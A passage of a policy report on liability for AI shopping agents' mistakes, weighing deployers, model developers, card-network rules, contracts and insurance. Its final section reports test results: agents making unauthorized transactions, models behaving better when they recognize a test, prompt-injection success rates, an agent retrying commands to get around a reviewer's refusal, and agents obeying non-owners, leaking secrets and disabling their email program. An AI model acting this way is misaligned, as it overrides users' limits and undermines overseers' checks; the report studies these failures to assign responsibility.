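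A more serious problem is that small deployers lack money. A legislature could require them to carry insurance, as most places require drivers to do, or make the store that hosts their agents pay when they cannot. Both measures would raise costs for new firms and favour large companies such as OpenAI and Google, which can cover their own losses. Exempting small firms would be worse, because a large company could then offer its riskiest agents through a small one.

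The last objection is that liability would drive useful products off the market. Ferguson made a version of this argument in the Rytr case, warning that penalizing the maker of a general-purpose tool for what others might do with it would discourage innovation. The danger seems small for ordinary shopping errors, since liability would add only a few cents to the price of a task. It is greater for agents whose mistakes cost more. For example, an agent that appeals medical bills for a $5 fee might save users an average of $300, while its errors cost them an average of $8. A liable deployer would have to charge at least $13, which is still far less than the average saving. But people who doubt that the appeal will succeed may refuse to pay that much, and a charity that offers the agent for free might have to shut it down.

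Rare, very large losses are an even harder problem, because a deployer cannot easily price something like the hack by Alice's agent. IMDA's group worried that strict liability could expose companies to losses with no clear boundary. One answer is to make deployers strictly liable only when an agent breaks a limit the user stated, and otherwise require proof of negligence. That would give the user who asked for one part a simple claim, but the cloud company's customers would still have to prove negligence, which is difficult.

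Deployers may also protect themselves by asking users to confirm everything. Each extra prompt is almost no burden to the deployer, but it uses up time that the agent was supposed to save. The settings in Article 26 would limit this, because users could turn off prompts they found tiresome. It would then be more reasonable for users who did so to bear part of a loss that a prompt would have prevented.

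## The case for charging the model developer

If an agent misreads "one part under $200" because of how the developer trained its model, every agent built on that model may make the same mistake, and only the developer can fix the model.

In the example with 20 deployers, retraining the model costs $150,000 and would save each deployer $30,000. No single deployer would pay for it, but a developer that had to bear the losses would, because retraining would save it $600,000.

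The developer can also learn about rare errors sooner. If an error happens once in ten million tasks, a deployer that runs a million tasks a year will see it about once a decade. A developer whose model serves 20 such deployers could hear of it twice a year if they report it. And a large developer can usually pay for the losses, unlike the three-person firm with $50,000.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, says that developers use their contracts to push liability onto smaller companies. If so, charging deployers may leave the loss with firms that can't fix the model.

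### What the economic research supports

Trout (2024) writes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that researchers find developers "tend to be the least-cost avoiders", but the two groups of legal scholars and economists cited there are both more cautious.

In *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) argue that producers should bear more of the liability for autonomous systems than for ordinary machines. The user of an ordinary machine controls it while it runs, so accidents depend heavily on the user's care. An autonomous system leaves the user less to control, so accidents depend more on the producer's design. But the operator (the owner or user) still decides where to use the system and gains from using it, so Buiten and colleagues would leave some liability with operators. They think that charging producers for every harm would be unfair,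 since much of the benefit of AI goes to other people.

The paper's examples of products include drones and self-driving cars, whose makers sell a finished product. The company that sells a finished agent is the deployer, so the paper's "producer" is closer to a deployer than to a model developer. The paper therefore supports moving losses from users to the companies that build agents, but it gives less guidance on how a deployer and a model developer should divide those losses.

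A court can charge two companies for an accident when safety needs care from both and it can't tell which one was careless. Suppose an accident costs €1 million. Its probability is 3% if both companies take care and 5% if either doesn't, so carelessness adds €20,000 to the expected loss. If the court finds that the risk was 5%, it charges each company €400,000 after an accident. Each company's expected payment is then 5% of €400,000, or €20,000. This matches the loss that carelessness adds, so each has the full incentive to take care. Splitting the loss equally would give each a weaker incentive. However, the court has to estimate both probabilities, which is difficult.

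In *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, Price and Cohen (2023) argue that hospitals should be broadly liable for negligent injuries on their premises, which is nearly the opposite of the conclusion Trout attributes to them. They point out that the same medical AI system can perform well in one hospital and badly in another, and liability gives hospitals a reason to adapt and monitor the systems they use. They would shift liability to the developer only if it kept secret the information hospitals need to do this.

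The hospital is a deployer in this report's terms. For shopping agents, the rule would make a developer pay if it knew that its model often misread quantities and didn't tell deployers. If the developer disclosed the problem, deployers would bear the loss, but they could add a confirmation step or choose another model. This is a good rule for known faults, because disclosure takes little effort. It helps less with faults that only retraining can fix, because 20 deployers who know about the fault still have to agree to share the cost of retraining.

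### Proving that the developer was careless

A user who sued the developer for negligence would have to connect the $1,800 loss to something the developer did wrong in training or testing the model. Many scholars think this is close to impossible because nobody can trace a model's output to a particular decision by its developer. Herbosch (2025) disagrees in *Liability for AI Agents*, and argues that courts can handle AI much as they already handle medical malpractice cases in which nobody knows whether better treatment would have cured the patient. On this view, accident law needs some adjustments for AI agents but no overhaul.

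A claimant could use error rates to show that careful testing would have prevented the mistake. Suppose the model misreads quantities once in 10,000 orders, and careful testing would have cut this to once in 50,000. Careful testing would then have prevented four errors in five, so it would probably have prevented the one in dispute. That meets the usual standard of proof in civil cases, "more likely than not". If careful testing would only have cut the rate to once in 15,000, it would have prevented one error in three, and the claim would fail.

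This all-or-nothing result is hard to defend, because the developer's carelessness caused a third of the errors and it would pay for none of them. Some American courts avoid the problem in medical cases by compensating patients for a lost chance of recovery. Buiten and colleagues describe a similar formula, under which a careless company pays this share of the loss:

(actual risk − risk with proper care) ÷ actual risk

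With the figures above, the user would recover $1,440 in the first case and $600 in the second. Over many claims, the developer would pay for the errors that proper care would have prevented. But a single user could never afford to establish the two error rates, so the formula would mostly help large groups of claimants or a bank that had refunded hundreds of customers.

### Treating the model as a defective product

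Product liability could spare the user from proving carelessness. US law distinguishes manufacturing defects from design defects. A bottle that leaves the factory with a crack has a manufacturing defect, and its maker is liable even if it took every precaution. If all the bottles are too thin, the defect is in the design, and the injured person usually has to show that a safer design was reasonably available, which is close to proving negligence.

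Every copy of a model is the same, so its errors look like design defects. Herbosch argues that courts should instead treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect. Users would then no longer have to propose a better way of building the model, but they would still need evidence about the data, which the developer holds.

Someone also has to decide how many errors make a model defective. Buiten and colleagues would ask whether the error rate across all systems running the same algorithm is acceptable. They reject the test of whether a careful person would have made the particular mistake. An AI system may make mistakes that no person would make and still make far fewer in total. By this standard, the order for ten parts is little evidence of a defect on its own. In *Product liability for defective AI*, Buiten (2024) later proposes that the standard should depend on how much the producer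 and the user each control the risk and know about it.

The European Union has gone further than the United States in applying these rules to software. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. According to Buiten and colleagues, the 1985 directive covered software on a DVD but might not have covered downloaded software. The revised directive also covers component makers, which can include the developer of a model inside someone else's agent. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product is defective when a defect is likely but excessively difficult to prove.

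The preamble to the EU's product directive names AI systems among the software it covers. Hyperdimensional's blog post *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* says the directive's software rules do not apply to AI systems, but it seems to confuse the directive with a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive. The Commission withdrew that proposal, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for legislation to fill the gap left by the withdrawal.

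### Why the ten-parts purchase falls outside

The revised directive lets people claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but not for purely financial losses. The user with ten parts suffered no injury and the parts work, so the user has no claim under the directive.

American courts reach a similar result through the *economic loss rule*, which generally prevents people from suing in negligence or product liability for a purely financial loss. In the leading case, *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), companies that had chartered four oil tankers sued the turbine maker for repair costs and lost income after the ships' turbines failed. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the turbines had damaged only themselves. It reasoned that buyers can protect themselves against such losses through warranties and insurance.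 Courts also worry that financial losses can spread without limit, since one failed product may cost thousands of businesses money.

| Loss caused by a defective agent | Revised EU directive | US negligence and product liability |
|---|---|---|
| $1,800 of unwanted parts | No claim | Usually no claim |
| Kitchen fire after the agent leaves a smart oven on | Claim | Claim |
| The user's family photos, deleted for good | Claim | Unsettled |
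| A shop's lost sales while its website is down | No claim | Usually no claim |

The reasoning in *East River* fits agent errors poorly when the deployer rents its model from a developer. The user has a contract only with the deployer, and so never had a chance to ask the developer for a warranty. The exceptions to the economic loss rule vary by state and mostly concern fraud, false statements and professional advice.

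Much of the academic case for charging developers focuses mainly on physical injury. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue argues that manufacturers and deployers should pay for all physical injuries from AI systems regardless of fault, but that the right rule depends on the type of harm. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of using negligence law to govern the companies that build large models, and also focuses mainly on physical injury.

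### Bills on developer liability

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks support using existing law to hold developers financially responsible. Legal experts told Eastland that this law may be too weak, and few precedents show who would have to pay. The economic loss rule supports their doubts when the losses are purely financial.

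Several bills in Congress would strengthen the law, but none had passed by early December 2026. Most respond to agents that hacked other companies, so they mainly protect outsiders.

The SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The cloud company that Alice's agent hacked would be an obvious claimant, but a user whose own agent bought too much is probably not a third party.

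Two other proposals have a similar focus. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the developers and the operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

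The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would do more for users. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. Deployers would be liable as developers if they substantially changed a system or misused it. As introduced, the bill counts financial injury as a harm, so it could cover the purchase of ten parts. The user would still have to prove that the model was defective.

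Other drafts would create a general duty of care. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September combined a duty of care with a ban on state AI laws. A federal duty could therefore leave some victims worse off if it replaced a state law that gave them a stronger claim.

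Some legislators want to protect developers instead. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would limit developers' liability if they disclosed how they had trained and tested their systems, according to VentureBeat's *Senators' RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. The bill resembles Price and Cohen's rule, and both are about professional uses of AI. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms" if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. These developers could still be liable for harm they caused intentionally or recklessly, but not for harm they caused through carelessness, however large it was.

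### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is the usual model for placing liability on a single party. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a nuclear plant must carry insurance that pays the victims of an accident, even if a supplier was at fault. If the damage exceeds this insurance, all the country's reactor operators contribute to a shared fund. Together, the insurance and the fund provide roughly $16 billion, and the act caps liability at about that amount.

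Trout proposes a similar scheme for AI events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable to outsiders, and nobody else would be liable. The law would cap the developers' liability and require them to carry insurance. Trout sets the cap far above what a developer could pay from its own funds, so victims would recover more from the insurance than from an unlimited claim against a bankrupt company.

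Compulsory insurance also turns an uncertain future loss into a bill the developer has to pay now. Trout expects the most successful developers to be among those that most underestimate the risk, and a premium would make them account for it. Insurers would also have reasons to inspect developers and fund safety research. Nuclear insurers already send engineers to inspect plants. When a utility ignored warnings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's own safety body, the institute took them to the utility's board and the regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer were dismissed as a result.

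The precedent is weaker on who should pay. Price-Anderson concentrates liability on the company that runs the reactor, though its insurance also protects the company that designed it. In AI, the nearest equivalent of the reactor's operator is the deployer. Nuclear law therefore supports having one insured payer, but Trout needs a separate argument for choosing the developer. That argument relies partly on research whose conclusions are more cautious than Trout's.

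The scheme fits rare, enormous losses that hit many people at once, such as an agent's attack on a power grid. Buiten and colleagues also favour strict liability for such losses, because a court can't easily work out how likely a rare event was or how likely it should have been. The Future of Life Institute has drafted a state bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harms, without proof of negligence or a defect.

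Ordinary purchasing errors are different because they are predictable. A deployer that runs a million tasks a year can expect about 100 such errors, and an ordinary insurer could price them from past claims. Making the developer the only payer would also remove the deployer's reason to add a confirmation step.

### Deployers and users may relax

In the example with 20 deployers, suppose the developer pays for every error. The developer retrains the model for $150,000, but the deployers, who pay nothing, drop their confirmation steps. The remaining losses are $2 million, so the total cost is $2.15 million. That is more than the $2 million total when only the deployers are charged, and much more than the $1.55 million total with both precautions.

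The developer can reply that it would make the confirmation step a condition of using its model. Each step costs a deployer $40,000 and would save the developer $70,000, so the developer could offer a discount that covers the cost and still save money. It could also cut off deployers that broke the agreement. This is reasonable for large customers, but checking thousands of small ones would be expensive. A law could instead charge the deployer first and let it recover the money from the developer when the model was at fault, although the amount would depend on the deployer's contract.

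Users too could become less careful, but the law could make them pay the first $50 of each loss, as it does for stolen debit cards.

Charging developers may also slow the spread of useful products. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024) find that giving the manufacturer of an autonomous system a larger share of liability can lead it to invest more in safety, but may slow the adoption of AI. The effect should be small for shopping errors. Once both precautions are in place, $600,000 of losses remain over 20 million tasks, which adds 3 cents to the cost of each task.

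### What the developer cannot see

A developer doesn't know most of the circumstances in which people use its model. When the model runs on the developer's servers, the words "one part under $200" pass through them, but the developer may not know what the approval screen shows or how much the card allows the agent to spend. Better training can't fully make up for a deployer giving an agent an unlimited card and no approval step.

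Even without watching each purchase, the developer can test whether the model confuses a price per part with a total budget, and train it to ask when an instruction is unclear. Its liability could then be limited to what it controls. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would treat developers as manufacturers unless someone else had substantially altered the model. But giving an agent a card with no spending limit doesn't alter the model, so courts would also have to consider how the deployer had set up the agent.

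### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Such a developer may be a university with little money or a company in a country where US judgments are hard to enforce. It can't repair copies that people have already downloaded and possibly retrained. If only developers were liable, a deployer could avoid the cost of errors by choosing a model whose developer nobody could sue.

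The best reply is to keep the deployer liable for the models it chooses. The revised EU directive takes this approach to the harms it covers. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is responsible for any defects the software introduces. When choosing a model, the deployer would then consider whether there is a developer who could be charged for losses. In the million-task example, it might pay up to 6 cents more per task for an equally reliable model whose developer agreed to cover the losses left after the confirmation step.

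## The case for contracts, network rules and insurance

A deployer and a developer can agree by contract who pays, for example if the deployer pays 6 cents more per task for the developer's promise to cover losses. Some people would settle the whole question this way, without a new law. The Consumer Bankers Association made that case in a January 2026 paper, after a symposium with banks, card networks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates. The paper concluded that Congress and regulators were unlikely to act soon and perhaps did not need to. It suggested private network rules for everyone in the chain, including developers, merchants, marketplaces and banks.

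Only a "distinct minority" at the symposium wanted legislation. Several people thought it was too early to legislate against risks that were still hypothetical, and others warned that an early answer from a regulator could become permanent. Industry standards can change faster than statutes. The association has an interest in avoiding legislation, since its members would pay if Congress capped users' losses. But it admits that consumers could have little recourse if serious harm comes before any new rules.

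### When bargaining works

The theory behind this position comes from Ronald Coase's article *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). In its best-known example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbour's land and eat the crops. Suppose they destroy $10 of crops a year and a fence costs $9 a year. The rancher will build the fence if the law makes him pay for the crops, and the farmer will build it if the law doesn't, so the law affects who pays for the fence but not whether it gets built.

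If bargaining were free, the same would be true of agent errors. In the million-task example, the deployer's confirmation step costs $40,000 and prevents $140,000 in losses. If the law left those losses with users, they would pay the deployer to add the step.

Coase knew that bargaining usually takes time or money, and much of the article is about what the law should do when it takes a lot of either. Suppose 10,000 users each give the agent 100 tasks a year. The confirmation step would save each user $14 a year and cost them $4. The net gain of $10 is too small to justify negotiating with a software company.

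A card network can set the terms for everyone at once. In October 2026, Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected that number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). If 1,000 banks each had to contract with 50 such companies, they would need 50,000 contracts, but they would need only 1,050 if all the banks and companies joined one network and accepted its rules.

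### Chargebacks and zero liability

Card networks already use their rules to move losses. In a *chargeback*, a cardholder disputes a payment and the cardholder's bank reclaims the money from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant. The merchant can contest the claim with evidence. The dispute must fit a reason listed by the network, such as fraud, counterfeit goods or goods that never arrived.

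The major US networks also have *zero-liability* policies, under which cardholders generally lose nothing to unauthorized payments, not even the $50 the law allows. The Consumer Bankers Association says the networks added this protection to encourage people to use cards, and that merchant fees help pay for it.

The ten-parts purchase fits none of the usual reasons for a chargeback, because the user's own agent placed the order and all ten parts arrived. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, found no dispute reason specific to agents in Visa's or Mastercard's public dispute guides. The user might still dispute a credit card charge by arguing that they never accepted the goods. Goodwin points out that the merchant usually bears the loss if such a claim succeeds, and that a merchant with too many chargebacks can lose the ability to take cards. The merchant would then pay for a mistake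 it had no part in.

### Signed records of what the user wanted

These disputes depend on what the user asked for, so several companies have designed ways to record it. Google announced one of them, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. It uses cryptographic signatures, which show who approved a record and whether anyone has changed it since. The law firm FBT Gibbons describes two signed records, an "intent mandate" that sets out the user's conditions and a "cart mandate" that sets out the exact order. A third record goes to the payment firms.

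If the user was away when the agent made the ten-parts purchase, the protocol would work roughly like this:

1. The user asks for one part under $200. The agent writes down its understanding of the request, with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry time. The user signs this intent mandate, for example with a fingerprint on their phone.
2. The agent takes the order to the merchant, which can see the intent mandate. The merchant signs a cart listing ten parts for $2,000, including shipping.
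3. If the merchant doubts that the cart matches the user's request, it can ask the user to confirm. Otherwise the agent goes ahead.
4. The bank and the card network receive a record telling them that an agent is making the purchase and that the user is not present.

At the second step, the merchant's software could compare the two records at almost no cost. The protocol therefore lets the merchant catch an error it could not have seen before, which is a reason to make the merchant bear some of the loss if it ignores an obvious mismatch.

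In a dispute, the outcome would depend on what the user signed. If the intent mandate was for one part and a total of $200, it would prove that the agent broke a stated limit. If it was for "parts under $200 each", the agent misread the request, but the user signed the misreading. If the user was present and signed the cart, they approved the order for ten parts.

The protocol provides evidence, but who pays still depends on a contract, a network rule or a court. The protocol also cannot record conditions that nobody mentioned, such as leaving enough time to clear customs between flights.

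FBT Gibbons describes a protocol from Stripe and OpenAI in which a payment code works only for one merchant and one total. This stops a seller from charging more than the agent agreed to, but it wouldn't stop the agent from agreeing to pay $2,000.

### Visa's and Mastercard's rules

Older network rules recognize payments the cardholder makes in person or online, and payments a merchant takes later with the cardholder's permission, such as a subscription renewal. An agent's purchase fits neither category well. Visa released a framework for these purchases on April 18, 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026).

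Goodwin explains that a company offering payments by agents must register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, enforce spending controls that match it and keep records. These duties cover several of the precautions a careful deployer would take. Complying protects the company from Visa's fines, but users can still sue it for breach of contract or for exceeding their instructions.

However, the cardholder seems to bear the cost of a mistake. TinyFish quotes a Visa rule that makes cardholders responsible for their agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". In another newsletter, TinyFish writes that the deployer, the company that provides the agent, supplies the payment code and the user's instruction but has no role in authorizing or settling the payment. A chargeback therefore can't directly make the deployer pay, although the deployer is often better placed than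 the merchant to prevent the error.

Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that Visa has confirmed its zero-liability promise covers agents' purchases. This seems to conflict with the rule TinyFish quotes. Both could be true if the promise covers payments by a thief or a hijacked agent, while the rule treats an agent's honest mistake as authorized. In that case, the user with ten parts would get nothing back.

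Visa's controls could still prevent the loss. Visa's *Security and Trust* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to buy shoes for no more than $100, and says the company's network checks each purchase against such limits in real time. A $200 limit would have blocked the $2,000 order. These checks also weaken the banks' argument that payment firms cannot see what the user wanted, at least on price.

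FBT Gibbons found that Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents in spring 2026. Mastercard has relied more on products such as Agent Pay, its programme for agents' purchases. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Deploys New Risk Insights to Support Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that Mastercard added trust services to it in September. Adams's *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (2026) reports that the two networks are also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol.

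These measures help payment firms recognize and control agents, but they don't make deployers pay for mistakes. The networks could write a rule that does, much as they once shifted fraud losses to encourage the use of chip cards. Worldpay, which processes payments for merchants, says no similar shift has happened for agents yet. A New York enforcement attorney told a banking conference in November 2026 that AI providers should bear the loss when their software goes beyond its instructions, PYMNTS reports.

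### What developers and deployers promise

Under the terms users accept, AI companies bear very little of the loss. OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025 limited its liability to $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Anthropic's consumer terms had the same $100 minimum but counted only the previous six months. A user paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, even after proving the company was at fault for the whole $1,800. Some countries' consumer laws override such limits, but few people would go to court to test whether they apply.

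Business customers get somewhat more protection, since both companies have offered to cover certain claims that their models infringe someone's copyright. This shows that a developer will accept a risk it can manage when customers want protection. But neither company's standard terms in 2025 offered similar cover for an agent's mistaken purchases. OpenAI's 2023 business terms also required customers to cover outsiders' claims about applications they built on its models. If the cloud company that Alice's agent hacked had sued OpenAI, a deployer on those terms might have had to cover OpenAI's costs.

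### How insurance could price safety

An insurance premium can reward a deployer for taking precautions. Suppose an insurer charges the deployer in the million-task example 25% more than its expected losses. Adding the confirmation step lowers the premium from $250,000 a year to $75,000, so the deployer saves $175,000 in premiums by spending $40,000 on the step. The insurer only needs to know that the step works, not how to build a better agent.

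The insurer also has to check that the deployer uses the step. If it charged every deployer the same premium, a deployer that dropped the step would save $40,000 and leave the extra losses to the insurer. Economists call this *moral hazard*, meaning that people take less care when someone else bears the loss. Insurers limit it by inspecting customers and making them pay part of each claim.

Insurance has two further weaknesses. First, liability insurance pays only what a company legally owes. If a deployer's terms limit its liability to $240 per user, it has little to insure, and its premium gives it little reason to prevent an $1,800 loss. Second, a judgment-proof firm with $50,000 can lose no more than that, so it has no financial reason to pay a $75,000 premium. A rule must therefore make the deployer liable and require it to buy insurance. A card network could do both when the deployer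 registers.

A few insurers sell policies for AI failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian firm Armilla and insurers in the Lloyd's of London market began offering cover for companies whose AI tools perform worse than expected. Such a policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, but perhaps not for ordinary mistakes at the expected rate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched the same year, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits, which give the insurer some evidence for setting its price.

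Other insurers have moved to exclude the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for other kinds of business cover, such as policies that cover professional mistakes. Berkley's exclusion matters more for bad purchases, because general liability policies mostly cover injuries and property damage and would rarely have paid for unwanted parts.

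Insurers worry most about many customers making claims at once. Twenty deployers that share a model and all use the confirmation step lose a total of $1.2 million a year. If a faulty update made errors ten times as common for a year, they would lose $12 million, and an insurer that covered all 20 could not count on good results at some to offset bad results at others. This worry could help safety if it led insurers to inspect the model, but at present it may lead them to refuse cover instead.

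### People who never agreed to the rules

Contracts don't bind outsiders. The customers whose documents became public when Alice's agent hacked the cloud company had no contract with her, her deployer or the model developer. They could not have bargained for more safety because they didn't know the agent existed, so they have to rely on the law.

Even within a network, strong parties can push losses onto weak ones. Goodwin expects large merchants to make agent providers accept the risk of disputed purchases, while smaller merchants are less likely to have that leverage. Cardholders do not negotiate network rules. The Consumer Bankers Association accepts that standard-setting bodies may favour the companies that write the standards. It also says it is unclear how contracts would come to include better consumer protections without an industry standard or a law.

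A network's rules also cover only payments made on that network. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay instantly in stablecoins. The protocol gives nobody a right to reverse a payment.

### Protection beyond the law

Supporters reply that card networks have often treated customers better than the law requires, because people spend more when they trust their cards. Their usual example, zero liability, is weaker evidence than it seems, because the networks gave up only the last $50 for a theft reported promptly. A network would have to take on the whole $1,800 to cover an agent's honest mistake.

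In April 2026, American Express announced plans to do almost exactly that for mistakes by AI agents registered with it. According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the protection would apply to its US credit cards when an agent sends the company a record of the purchase the user approved and then buys something different. It would cover the full charge and other reasonable costs.

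The user with ten parts would probably qualify if they had approved one part under $200. They would first have to try to return the goods, and could file a claim if the seller refused. A user who asked for the "best" laptop might get nothing, because the company may reject claims based on subjective instructions. These conditions reduce the risk of paying people who have merely changed their minds.

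Musat reports that American Express would also protect merchants from chargebacks when the agent was at fault, so the loss would not shift to them. The company can make this promise more easily than Visa because it usually issues the card, runs the network and deals with the merchant itself. It doesn't need to persuade thousands of banks to share the cost, and it can refuse to register agents that make too many mistakes.

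This is good evidence that competition can produce protection without a new law, but it comes from one company at a time when the protection cost little to offer. Fortune (2026) reported at the time of the announcement that relatively few people were using agents to buy things. American Express also reserves the right to change the terms at any time, so it could narrow the protection if agents became popular and claims rose.

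## What each party can do to prevent an agent error

Making a party pay prevents losses only if that party can do something about them. AI developers publish the most evidence on how to prevent agent errors, because they test their models before release and report the results in documents called *system cards*. Banks, marketplaces and small deployers publish very little. The largest developers also run agents of their own, so many of their tests measure a model together with a deployer's safeguards.

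### Better models

One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) resembles the ten-parts purchase. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplace software, including email, a web browser and sales tools. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, easily confused items and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, made unauthorized transactions at a rate of 38.0%. The rate for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was 6.8%. "Unauthorized" here means the user had not approved the transaction; the law would not necessarily treat it like a theft.

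Error rates in real use are probably far lower, because OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke errors. OpenAI also tested the models on ordinary work, using 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. Each model produced the next stretch of work while another AI system imitated the software tools. A monitor flagged actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times, or about once in 740 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra 34 times, or about once in 1,600.

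New models are not always safer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though it rarely did so. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which it tested in June 2026, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. In the coding simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it recognized a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, did not consider the model's low rate of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way because it so often recognized a test.

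Developers have made the fastest progress against hidden instructions in web pages and emails. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported on tests of an Anthropic model that operates a computer through its screen. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5, a later Anthropic model, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 tries succeeded against it 2.0% of the time. The attack success rate on a Gray Swan test was 8.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Anthropic and OpenAI may not have used the same attacks.

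Low failure rates still matter when many agents visit the same page. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. If 10,000 equally resistant agents read a product listing with hidden instructions, about 21 would obey them.

System cards rarely give the cost of these measures. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions that monitoring all of Astra's tool use for customers has a "significant compute cost", but gives no figure.

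### What deployers can add

A deployer's simplest precaution is a written policy that tells the agent when to stop and ask the user. OpenAI repeated its workplace test with such a policy, which its users get by default:

| Model | Unauthorized transactions without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
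| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

With the policy, two of the three older models made fewer unauthorized transactions than Astra made without it, and the third, Sol, came close. A small deployer that rents an older model can therefore prevent many errors with a page of instructions. But the test shows only that agents stopped to ask, not whether a real user would have noticed that the order was for ten parts.

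Unlike a policy, a limit in ordinary software, such as a spending cap on the card, doesn't depend on the model to follow it. OpenAI lets businesses restrict Astra to approved websites and applications and control its uploads and downloads. These limits take little effort to set, but they also block legitimate work outside them.

Deployers can have a second AI model review risky actions before the agent takes them. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that a reviewer of this kind in Claude Code, its coding agent, wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The agent also has to accept the reviewer's decision. When OpenAI tested this, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a refusal 5% of the time, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did.

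*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen with few of these controls. Six agents had email accounts, chat, lasting memory and unrestricted access to their own virtual computers, and they could edit their own operating instructions. Twenty researchers spent two weeks using them and trying to break them. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed sensitive information or used computing resources without limit. One agent had no tool for deleting an email that someone wanted kept secret, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the secret was gone.

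The study documents eleven cases of this kind, along with some attacks that failed, but it was not designed to measure how often such cases occur. The models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, were strong for early 2026, so much of the blame probably lies with the permissions. For example, an agent can disable its email program only if it is allowed to change its own email settings.

A deployer also has to repeat its tests whenever it changes models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for companies that build on the model, warns that the model behaves differently from earlier ones and includes a section on approvals. Publishing this guidance takes the developer little effort, but it helps only if deployers act on it.

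### What platforms and payment firms can see

A marketplace controls which offers an agent sees and in what order. Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. The agents' choices depended heavily on where a product appeared on the page, and different models favoured different positions. A person who asks for the best laptop may therefore get one that the agent chose because of its position on the page.

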